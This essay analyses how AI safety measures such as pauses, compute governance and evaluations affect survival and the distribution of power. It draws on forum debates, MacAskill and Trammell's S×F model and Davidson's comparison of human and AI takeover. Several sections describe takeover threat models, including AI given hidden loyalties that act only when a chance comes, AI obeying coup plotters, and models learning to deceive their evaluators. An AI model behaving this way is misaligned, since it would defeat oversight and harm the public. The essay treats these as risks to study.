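# How Common AI Safety Interventions Affect Human Survival and Who Shapes the Future

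## What are survival effects and trajectory effects?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The most serious concern in the field is that a future AI system, or many acting together, could outperform people at nearly everything and pursue goals its makers never intended. Such a system might kill everyone or take control permanently. A second concern is that even if people stay in charge, those who control the most capable AI could gain more power over everyone else than any government has ever had. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many measures against the first danger, and most of these also affect the second.

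Six of these interventions come up most often. A pause is a halt, voluntary or required by law, to training AI models more capable than existing ones. Compute governance is control over who may buy the chips used to train and run AI, how many they may buy, and what they may use them for. Interpretability is research into the inner workings of trained models. Programmers do not design these workings line by line; they emerge from training. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, run before or after release by its developer, a government body or an outside group. Safety culture is the habits, incentives and internal rules that determine whether staff at an AI company raise dangers and whether anyone acts on them. Open-weights policy concerns whether governments or companies should restrict the publication of a model's trained parameters (its "weights"). Publishing them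 lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify the model.

Each of the six interventions can have a survival effect and a trajectory effect. The **survival effect** is the change in the chance that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control to AI. The **trajectory effect** is the change in who holds power after survival and what values guide their use of it. Suppose a government worried about accidents merges every leading AI company into one state laboratory, which then works slowly and carefully. The merger might well lower the odds that an AI system escapes control, which would be a positive survival effect. It would also give whoever runs the laboratory power that nobody outside can check, which would be a large trajectory effect whatever one thinks of the government.

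### Three meanings of "survival"

Both definitions depend on the word "survival", which people who argue about AI use in at least three ways. The confusion became apparent in March 2025, when Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, to a week called the Existential Choices debate. Readers considered whether the next person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by raising the value of futures in which "we" survive, and placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In a footnote, Tremlett defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life, and this definition caused most of the confusion.

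In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the survival of humans from the survival of Earth-originating intelligent life. By his definition, humans survive as long as some member of the human lineage exists, including descendant species and uploads (human minds that run on computers). Earth-originating intelligent life survives as long as anything intelligent that began on Earth exists, so it could survive even if humans did not. For example, an AI might kill every human and build its own civilisation, or another species might evolve higher intelligence after humans are gone.

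The third sense is the absence of an existential catastrophe, which depends on how good the future is, not on who is alive in it. Tremlett's announcement counted a world under an immortal dictator and a world stuck forever in pre-industrial scarcity as existential risks, though people survive in both. *Supplement*, by MacAskill and Philip Trammell (Forethought, 2025), sets 100% at the value of a "best feasible" future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over how good the future could be. An existential catastrophe is then any event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, or less than a thousandth as good as the best feasible one. A dictator's world might easily be better than that, so this definition is stricter than Tremlett's. MacAskill (2026) reposted the essay on the forum in April 2026 for a week on the same theme.

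Five imagined futures show how far the senses diverge. The last column applies the definition behind the survival effect.

| Future | Do humans persist? | Does some intelligent life from Earth persist? | Has the world avoided existential catastrophe? | Has humanity neither died out nor permanently lost control to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills every human and spares most other mammals | No | Only if another species evolves intelligence | Only if another species evolves intelligence | No |
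| AI kills every human and builds a civilisation of minds that live good lives | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI kills every human and spreads machines that feel nothing | No | Yes, on the literal wording | No | No |
| AI takes permanent control and keeps people alive | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the AI does with the future | No |
| One immortal human dictator rules everyone | Yes | Yes | Depends on how bad the rule is | Yes |

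MacAskill's main point in the symposium concerns the second sense of survival, which Tremlett had chosen. If survival means that some intelligent life persists, then a misaligned AI that killed every human would count as survival, because the AI would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. Most work on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, would therefore count as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Under the statement's wording, someone who believes that the most important task in the world is to stop a superintelligence from killing every human could still belong on the side that ranks extinction work second. MacAskill predicted that few people who understood the statement would vote for it.

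*Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collected the voters' comments, which show that some voters had answered different questions. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against putting extinction work first because he took the existential risk from AI to be almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Another reader asked whether he had the scale upside down. William Kiely thought the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour. During the week Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival and a world run by an unconscious AI would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt disliked this. People who disagree about what has moral value would then disagree about what extinction is, and he asked what would happen if only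 a small component of the AI system mattered morally.

He preferred a list that MacAskill had offered in Tremlett's symposium, whose four aims were to ensure that intelligent life from Earth has any future at all, make human-controlled futures more likely, make human-controlled futures better, and make AI-controlled futures better. Cotton-Barratt would have separated the first two aims from the last two, which is nearly the same as the distinction between survival effects and trajectory effects.

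### What the estimates in the debate measured

Fin Moorhouse, who has written several essays with MacAskill, asked the guests how likely they thought extinction, as Tremlett had defined it, was this century. His own estimate was much less than 1%, because he counted surviving AIs as intelligent life and struggled to think of an AI catastrophe that would leave no AI behind. Asteroids and similar threats seemed improbable to him anyway. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for a different event, a "point of no return" this century in which a catastrophe kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology ever evolves again and all life dies out within a billion years or so. Greg Colbourn, a donor to and advocate for Pause AI, which campaigns for a global moratorium, put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere at about 90%, on the path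 the world was then following and without a well-enforced ban on building one. He thought AI successors probably would not count as life or matter morally, so he did not treat their survival as avoiding extinction.

One person could hold all of these numbers at once, or at least the first and the last, because Colbourn's catastrophe leaves an AI behind, which is not extinction on Moorhouse's reading. In the comments on Tremlett's announcement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a misaligned AI takeover would kill nearly all humans within a century perhaps a third of the time. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 15% (an invented number) and ignores every other risk. Using Greenblatt's guess, that person should put the chance of human extinction at 5%, the chance that humanity will die out or lose control at 15%, and the chance that all intelligent life from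 Earth will vanish at close to zero.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these estimates. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a model that multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future that follows. He describes Surviving as avoiding near-term catastrophes "like extinction or permanent disempowerment", and gives, as close to his own view, a chance above 80% that humanity does so this century. That leaves under 20% for roughly the kind of event Colbourn fears, though MacAskill counts only outcomes of almost no value. A change of question can therefore explain the difference between Moorhouse's figure and something like 20%, but the difference between 20% and 90% is mostly a disagreement about AI. Colbourn holds that nobody has shown, even in theory, that people can align or control a superintelligence, while Tyler John, another of the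 guests, saw a "large minority chance" that people will align one this century.

The same pattern appears outside the debate. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill cited extinction estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. He compared these with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century. Different people answered different questions, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to wording.

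Some researchers ask directly about a combined outcome. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees of a Harvard event in March 2026 how likely unimpeded AI development is to cause "extinction or severe disempowerment", and matched 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. This wording is close to the definition behind the survival effect. The sample is a poor guide to wider opinion because the attendees had come to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote.

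### The meaning in use, and what it leaves out

From here on, survival means that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control to AI. Humanity includes people's descendants, whether biological or uploaded. This definition fits the ordinary sense of AI safety, in which preventing an AI takeover is the central case of protecting survival, even if the AI would have spared people. It also lets people agree on whether humanity has survived without first agreeing on which futures are worth having.

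This definition has drawbacks. It counts an AI civilisation as a loss even if that civilisation is a good one. Whether rule by AI is a loss needs a separate argument, which depends partly on the moral status of AI. The definition also counts a permanent human tyranny as survival, so all of the tyranny's badness has to be counted as a trajectory effect. Work to make AI-controlled futures better, one of the four aims on MacAskill's list, fits neither category. The definition also ignores who might replace humans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill put the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation above 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He put the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50% if nobody from Earth did. He estimated that if those replacements would be as good as humans in expectation,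 preventing human extinction might be worth something like 75% less than it first appears. A survival effect is only a change in the probability of survival, and the value of that change has to be estimated separately.

Nearly everyone now alive gains from survival, but a trajectory effect usually has losers. In Tremlett's symposium, John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values. He called this description cynical and oversimplified, but also roughly his own view. Ozzie Gooen raised a similar concern in the comments that Tremlett collected. He wrote that if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe for their aims, others get 5% less, and he was wary of encouraging other communities to think in those terms.

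Most of these writers take a long view, on which a trajectory effect matters only if it lasts. A good constitution that collapses after thirty years has improved only thirty years out of a possible many millions. In Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, put it to MacAskill that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions seem likely to fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse, was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. It could come through institutions that advanced AI enforces, including rulers whom AI keeps alive indefinitely, or through the settlement of star systems that their first owners can always defend. Smaller changes could still matter if they influence a later lock-in. Mogensen's intuition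 was still that extinction is at least as likely, though he granted that much depends on what lock-in means. MacAskill later described the mechanism in Forethought's essay. A dominant power trains an AI to enforce a constitution, gives it the means to do so, stores copies in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. He also argued that an AI that took over would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so anyone who thinks it hopeless to predict or influence how good civilisations will be has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover either. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises an objection that seems to me harder to answer. An event can narrow the range of possible futures and leave their expected value about the same, since immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their mistakes or might live long enough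 to learn from them.

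## How can one intervention be scored on both effects?

A survival effect is a change in a probability, while a trajectory effect is a change in how good the future is likely to be, so it makes no sense to add them. But a good future is worth something only if humanity reaches it, so its expected value is the chance of reaching it multiplied by how good it would be on average. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the Forethought supplement by MacAskill and Trammell that supplied the strict definition of existential catastrophe above, expresses this as a formula, and a rule for scoring interventions follows from it.

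### Deriving the formula

They measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Total extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. They then split the expected value of an action into what happens before 2100 and everything after. Anyone who accepts longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most, can ignore the first part when comparing actions. If "survive" means that nothing by 2100 has all but guaranteed a worthless future, and the vertical bar means "given that", the second part is:

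EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future | survive) + P(not survive) × EV(future | not survive)

The second product is roughly zero by definition. The first product needs one more split, because a civilisation that gets through this century could still die in the next, and almost all of the future's value would die with it. Three factors remain: the chance of surviving this century (S, for Surviving), the chance of surviving later centuries given survival in this one, and the average value of the future if both happen (F, for Flourishing). MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the middle factor and that it is the same for every action under comparison. A constant that multiplies every option does not alter their ranking, so they divide it out:

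EV ≈ S × F

Several readers of Forethought's forum post objected to the assumption about later centuries. They argued that what matters is existential security, a lasting reduction in risk, and that getting to 2100 is a much easier target. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally, so the comparison is unchanged. I think he is right about the comparison, but his reply is less helpful for scoring a single intervention that might itself change the later risk. For example, a worldwide surveillance regime built to stop dangerous AI projects might also prevent engineered pandemics for centuries, and scoring it would require putting the middle factor back. MacAskill also quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a civilisation that survives this century is more than 50% likely to reach a state robust enough to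 last. If so, an intervention could at most double that probability, which limits how much the middle factor could matter. A note in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the essays, adds that loosening the assumption would probably strengthen the case for working on F, because actions that lower later risk look more like work on F than work on S.

Raising S would do harm if F were below zero, meaning that the average surviving future was worse than nothing. One reader gave the example of a future full of suffering digital minds that people had created to use. MacAskill agreed with the reader that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good, though he granted that any particular attempt to improve the future might also backfire.

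### The break-even rule

Suppose an intervention changes S by ΔS and F by ΔF. Expected value then changes by

F × ΔS + S × ΔF + ΔS × ΔF

The last term is tiny for small changes, so we can drop it. Dividing the rest by S × F gives ΔS/S + ΔF/F, the proportional change in S plus the proportional change in F. The intervention helps if this sum is positive and harms if it is negative, so an equal proportional fall in F cancels a gain in S.

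MacAskill and Trammell illustrate their model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point increases this to 0.081, while raising F by one point increases it to 0.088, a gain eight times as large. A government that made survival one point likelier, but lowered the average future from 10% of the best feasible value to about 9.88%, would leave the expected value at about 0.08 (0.81 × 0.0988).

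The table below applies the rule to other estimates. The S values of 0.65, 0.95 and 0.99 come from the range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable. The value of 0.1 is for someone who, like Colbourn, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90%.

| S | F | Fall in F that cancels a one-point gain in S | The same fall as a share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.77 points | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 points | 1.25% |
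| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.053 points | 1.05% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 points | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 point | 10% |

The last column, the proportion of F a person should give up for one more point of survival, depends only on S and not on how good they expect the future to be. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely should accept eight times as large a proportional loss of F for the same gain in survival as someone who thinks it is 20% likely. Two people could therefore agree about everything a centralising measure would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

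MacAskill and Trammell use their numbers to argue that there is more to gain from raising F than from raising S. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02 to expected value, while raising F to its ceiling would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk. The claim holds whenever S is larger than F, so with F at 0.1 it holds for anyone who puts the risk below 90%, though the gap narrows as the risk rises. *Beyond Existential Risk*, also published by Forethought, directs this argument against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of putting the reduction of existential risk first. These comparisons measure how much there is left to gain, not how far a given intervention moves S or F.

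### Which worlds an intervention saves

The rule so far assumes that the worlds an intervention rescues are as good, on average, as the worlds that would have survived anyway. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) questions this with two hypotheses about human psychology. Under the first, violence keeps declining until humanity is permanently at peace. Under the second, some anger always remains and keeps producing world wars and mass torture. If the future is very good under the first and very bad under the second, someone could reasonably support stopping asteroids, which threaten both kinds of world, but oppose work against nuclear war, which mostly saves the violent kind. A commenter replied that many catastrophes would be accidents, and so would be weak evidence of how violent people are. Trammell conceded that much of the work against nuclear war also reduces accidents, so the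 two causes might not differ much.

In Forethought's supplement, he and MacAskill illustrate this with numbers. A world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk, so F averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. Suppose your intervention prevents a catastrophe. The world you saved would be badly run 19 times out of 20, since 0.5 × 0.38 is 0.19 and 0.5 × 0.02 is 0.01. Its expected F is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so saving it is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest. By the same arithmetic, a fall in F of about 0.024 points across all surviving worlds, rather than 0.125, would cancel a one-point gain in S.

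If anything, these figures understate the effect, because F is meant to be the average value of the future given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often. In this example, F averages about 12% among the worlds that survive without help, so the rescued worlds are about a sixth as good as those.

It is much less clear whether real AI risk works this way. A commenter on Forethought's post argued that competition between scientists, companies and countries has been one of the most positive forces in human development, but that it also drives AI risk. If so, a world with a single all-powerful authority might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish, and the dangerous worlds would be the ones most worth saving. MacAskill doubted that competition's past successes are much evidence about a world after advanced AI, though he said he felt torn about centralisation. Another reader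 said his estimate of the risk depended mostly on technical matters, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that if your action made the difference, nobody else had done what was needed, and such a world is probably badly run in other ways too.

That answer seems strongest for an extra researcher or a marginal grant. It is weaker for an intervention that needs many governments to cooperate, since cooperation on AI is some evidence that a world is well run. In 2018, Trammell asked how far the success of such intermediate steps should count as evidence that the saved world will go well, but he left the question open. He and MacAskill also describe a possibility that favours saving dangerous worlds. If very efficient AI algorithms exist, capabilities arrive faster, which raises takeover risk, but the maximum value that anyone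 could create with a given amount of computation is also higher. They think this effect is weaker than the first one, but call the matter debatable.

### How hard it is to change F

MacAskill calls tractability, meaning how much difference extra effort makes, the strongest argument against his view, and for this reason he places work on F only "in the same ballpark" as work on S. In the supplement, he and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on S but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel.

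MacAskill and Trammell's reasons for pessimism are mostly about what people want. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, so they infer that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Once people see a threat to survival clearly, some of that willingness should turn into action. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about who should own other star systems, and some people would resist improvements that require them to give something up, such as legal rights for AI systems. There are also fewer things that one actor can do alone. A company can invest in alignment research on its own, but rules about AI rights or space need governments to agree. Finally, the fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive before any new field produces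 results. MacAskill and Trammell think their case looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

On the other side, they cite the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, they had doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it. By 2025, dozens of organisations were working on it. Early work can also tackle small versions of later problems. For example, researchers can develop alignment methods on present-day models, and governments can settle rights over asteroid mining before anyone can claim a distant star.

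The objection matters more to someone choosing a career than to someone scoring a safety measure. Even if raising F on purpose is hard, a measure aimed at survival can change F unintentionally, and lowering F may be much easier than raising it. For example, a law that left only one company licensed to train frontier models would immediately change who holds power.

A weaker version of the objection still applies. If nobody can foresee which way a change in power would push F, the best estimate of ΔF is close to zero, and the score depends almost entirely on the survival effect. jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, made a related complaint about the forum's debate, that few interventions differ predictably in how they affect survival and how they affect the quality of the future. This may well be true of some of the six interventions. One way to check is to ask which futures each intervention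 makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

### An invented example with four outcomes

Four outcomes are enough to separate most of the cases that people argue about: extinction with no intelligent successors, rule by AI, rule by a few people, and shared rule, in which power is spread widely. The table below gives each outcome a probability and a value. It also shows how the probabilities would shift under a centralising measure, which moves control of advanced AI towards fewer actors, and a decentralising measure, which moves it towards more. **All the numbers are invented.** Multiplying each shift by the outcome's value gives how much that shift changes expected value.

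| Outcome | Value | Probability now | Shift from centralising | Contribution | Shift from decentralising | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Rule by AI | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.0008 | +0.01 | +0.0002 |
| Rule by a few | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.08 | +0.0040 | −0.06 | −0.0030 |
| Shared rule | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.0060 | +0.04 | +0.0080 |
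| Total | | 1.00 | 0 | **−0.0028** | 0 | **+0.0052** |

As its supporters promise, the centralising measure makes extinction and rule by AI less likely, and it raises the chance that humanity survives in control from 0.75 to 0.80. Expected value still falls, from 0.1165 to 0.1137, because all five percentage points gained go to rule by a few, as do three more taken from shared rule, which is worth four times as much. In terms of the break-even rule, S rises by 6.7% while F, the average value of futures under human control, falls by 7.9%, from 0.150 to about 0.138.

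The two percentages don't quite account for the whole loss, because S is defined differently here than in the model. Here rule by AI counts as a failure to survive, although it has a value of 0.02. MacAskill and Trammell would count it as Surviving, since 0.02 is well above their threshold of 0.001. On their definition the measure raises S only from 0.95 to 0.96. According to a note in MacAskill's collected edition, they considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control but decided against it, partly because the boundary is blurry and partly because a future under AI control need not be worthless. The choice of definition doesn't affect the totals in the table, which depend only on the probabilities and values.

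The result depends heavily on the value of rule by a few. If that value is above 0.085 and nothing else changes, the centralising measure does good. People disagree about how good or bad such rule would be, and people with other moral views would fill in the whole column differently. The measure would also come out slightly positive if it took only one point from shared rule instead of three and still reduced extinction and rule by AI as much. Its supporters could therefore accept every value in the table and dispute only the three-point estimate.

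The decentralising measure, by contrast, lowers the chance of survival from 0.75 to 0.73 but raises expected value by 0.0052, because more people share power in the futures where humanity survives. That gain would disappear if the measure raised the risk of extinction by 3.6 points instead of one, with the extra probability coming out of shared rule. The measure would lower expected value if rule by a few were worth more than about 0.137, because most of the probability it moves comes from that outcome. If rule by a few is worth between 0.085 and 0.137, both measures are better than doing nothing, and above about 0.107 the centralising one is better.

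### Riché's two axes

Maxime Riché, who has written a series of posts on what alien civilisations would mean for longtermist priorities, instead asks how likely humanity is to found a civilisation that spreads through space, and how likely that civilisation is to be aligned if it exists. If an AI killed everyone and then settled the galaxy, humanity would count as having founded such a civilisation, but not an aligned one. According to a reply in the discussion of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, "aligned" here means pursuing the best values there are, rather than obeying people, or, for those who doubt that objectively best values exist, pursuing values that give human preferences no more weight than those of aliens.

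Riché separates the two chances because he thinks alien civilisations would largely replace us. He estimates that they would eventually take about 84% of the resources humanity would have used and get about 90% as much value from each unit. About 75% of the value would therefore survive our absence, so preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. MacAskill reached a similar discount by a different route. On Riché's view, a misaligned AI that spreads does active harm, because it takes resources that aliens might have used well.

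He then compares four idealised kinds of work. The table gives the marginal value of each in his optimistic scenario, in which alignment succeeds half the time and a misaligned AI founds a space-faring civilisation half the time.

| Kind of work | What it makes more likely | Value if nobody would replace us | Value if 75% would survive our absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing nuclear and biological risks | Founding a space-faring civilisation | 0.67 | 0.17 |
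| "Plan B" AI safety | A misaligned AI never founding one | 0 | 0.50 |
| AI safety as mostly practised | Founding one and its being aligned, with effort split equally | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| AI safety aimed purely at alignment | Its being aligned if it exists | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Riché also ran a version that accounts for probabilities being harder to move when they are already close to 0 or 1. This changed the gaps but not the order.

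Riché applies the distinction to particular kinds of AI safety work, and calls the results speculative. Preventing misuse, controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and pausing development may mostly prevent early disasters without making later systems more likely to be aligned. An early misaligned AI might be strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to survive afterwards and spread. If people stop it and then lose to a stronger one that can spread, aliens are worse off than if the early one had succeeded. Riché thinks it unlikely that this would make such work harmful overall. Evaluations also become somewhat less important, because they are partly meant to prevent the same early disasters. But he also lists extra time for alignment research as a benefit of preventing misuse and controlling AI. A pause could provide extra time too, which would raise the chance of alignment.

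His axes are a poor fit for questions about who holds power. A dictator's space empire and a democratic one both count as founding a civilisation, and his model can't represent a mediocre future because it gives any civilisation a value of either one or zero. The axes do help show that the four-outcome example assumes extinction has a value of 0. If 75% of the expected value of the other outcomes remained after our extinction, extinction would be worth about 0.092, which is more than rule by AI or rule by a few. The centralising measure would then lower expected value by 0.0037 instead of 0.0028, and the decentralising one would raise it by 0.0061 instead of 0.0052.

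I don't put much weight on the 75%. The estimate of 84% depends on accepting some form of evidential decision theory, under which you should choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Riché's 80% interval for how much value aliens would get from each unit of resources runs from 0.25 to 2 times what humanity would get. Both results in the example keep the same sign throughout that interval, because each measure moves only one percentage point of probability into or out of extinction.

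## Is rule by a few people better or worse than rule by AI?

In the invented example above, rule by AI was worth 0.02 and rule by a few people was worth 0.05. Many safety measures make rule by AI less likely and rule by a few people more likely, so it matters a great deal which is actually worth more, and by how much.

In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Helen Toner explained why so many safety measures tend to concentrate AI in a few hands. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and once sat on OpenAI's board. If racing makes companies take more risks, having fewer leading companies helps, because two can coordinate more easily than ten. A government can also regulate a handful of companies more easily than dozens. Her objection is that even if the measures prevent the worst accidents, a very small number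 of people will then hold an extremely powerful technology, and in the past that has usually gone badly for everyone else. She thought AI might concentrate power anyway, because only rich companies and governments can afford to train the best models. Strict rules could add to this by keeping newcomers out.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he thinks people have hardly examined the instinct to respond by centralising access, which lets a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

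Even if only a few organisations develop AI, control over it doesn't have to rest with a few people, though. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates how many organisations develop AI, how many provide it, and how many people decide what it does. One company could train every leading model and license them to hundreds of others, or keep them to itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging all the Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. The merged project would have no Western rivals to race against, but also none to check it, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. China might respond by speeding up, so the effect on the wider race is unclear.

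### How a few people could seize power

Past coups needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and workers to keep turning up. AI could do much of this work instead. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could let a small group take over. MacAskill summarises them in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).

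AI systems that obey an individual leader instead of an institution could help that leader seize power. Wiblin gave the example of AI-operated military equipment, such as a tank. If the tank follows every order, a general planning a coup no longer needs soldiers willing to join in. If it judges for itself whether an order is lawful, it might judge badly, and an enemy could exploit that. Armies already expect human soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and Toner thought they could in theory apply the same rules to AI. She added that military planners still thought of AI as a tool and had hardly begun to discuss the question.

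Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty that its users and testers can't detect. Such a model might do ordinary work in ministries and armies for years, and act on that loyalty only when a chance came. Wiblin pointed out that methods for finding these loyalties might also expose goals that a model had picked up by accident, so the same research could reduce the risk of takeover both by a few people and by AI.

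A small group might have exclusive access to AI that plans strategy, hacks computers or designs weapons far better than anyone else can. MacAskill describes how such a group could end up ruling without planning a coup. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whom or what it obeys. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve any changes to the rules. If the superintelligence soon did more than 99% of the economy's work, the board would eventually decide what happens to the world. The board could give power back, but nobody could force it to.

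MacAskill's suggested safeguards include military AI from several suppliers, oversight by more than one branch of government, security strict enough to limit what even senior executives can do, and rules that require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups.

A human coup might also end in rule by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could easily take power for itself. The commenter added that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, because an AI strong enough to take over a country would have handed control to the plotters.

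### Davidson's argument that AI might rule better

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he called the piece a rough research note and had limited confidence in its conclusions.

His first premise is that AI systems behave better than people. People fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas he found the models of early 2025 kind, patient and honest. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. Society tries to reward good conduct, but it can't see people's thoughts or watch them all the time, whereas AI companies can watch a model constantly during training. During reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward it for answers that people judge helpful, harmless and honest.

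Davidson raises two objections to this himself. First, people reward a model for appearing good, so a superhuman model might learn to trick them. Second, companies are running out of internet data, and he expected them to rely more on automated tasks with automated scoring, such as writing software. This could teach a model to dislike missed deadlines or love hard problems, which would be poor motives for a ruler. An AI with such motives might spend most of the future's resources on things that are worthless to people, although he expects some of the kindness to survive. Beyond these two objections, the models he observed had no chance to rule anything. People tend to behave better when they have little power, so a polite assistant is weak evidence about what an AI would do with the world.

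The next premise is that we should compare the kinds of people and AIs that would actually seize power, rather than the average person and the average AI. Davidson pictures this as two bell curves of values with a cut-off. An AI's values may be better on average than a person's, but we know much less about them, so the AI's curve is wider and more of it lies in the very bad range. If only those below the cut-off seize power, the AIs that do so may be worse than the people.

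He then rejects this picture, because whether someone seizes power depends only partly on how good their long-term aims are. Respect for law, property and other people's freedom matters more. An AI that wanted a wonderful future and cared about nothing else would still want to take over. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that companies had failed to make AI cooperative, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values. Among people, Davidson expects a strong selection effect for bad traits. Those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy), and some are sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with merely strange goals would not be.

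The table illustrates this with **invented numbers**. The average person's values score 0, and higher is better. In the fourth column, only those who score below −2 seize power. In the last column, the same share of each group seizes power, but the least cooperative members are the ones who do. Lack of cooperation correlates with bad values at 0.8 among people and 0.3 among AIs.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share that seizes power | Average score of those who seize power, if bad values decide | The same average, if lack of cooperation decides |
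|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 15.9% | −3.6 | −0.4 |

The AIs are worse than the people in the fourth column and better in the last, though they would be worse there too if their correlation were above about 0.63. Nobody has measured anything like these correlations in systems capable of taking over, so the argument depends on a guess about whether training that fails to make an AI obedient can still make it kind.

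Davidson also thinks an AI ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in dealing with threats or with technologies that could destroy civilisation. He calls this "a very big deal", but he grants in his summary that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, which makes it a much weaker reason to prefer AI rule.

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was also posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In the comments there, a reader who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that people at the center often discussed the question. As this reader remembered it, several of them had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, for reasons that Davidson's post also covers.

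The comparison is also different for people alive now. Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned AI takeover would kill nearly everyone about a third of the time. A dictator has much less reason to do so and may care about at least some people. Someone who cares mostly about the next hundred years could therefore prefer a human takeover even if Davidson is right about the distant future.

### Would a secure ruler improve?

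Davidson notes that people often do harm for practical reasons, which mostly disappear for someone who already rules the world and has abundant technology. Seth Herd uses this point to make a much more optimistic case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

Herd starts with why rulers have hurt people in the past. They needed their subjects' labour, wanted their land or rubber, feared rebellion, and got bad information from frightened advisers. He cites the "Ryazan miracle" in the Soviet Union, in which a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour, have no reason to fear a revolt, and be able to ask for the truth at any time and make everyone rich at almost no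 cost.

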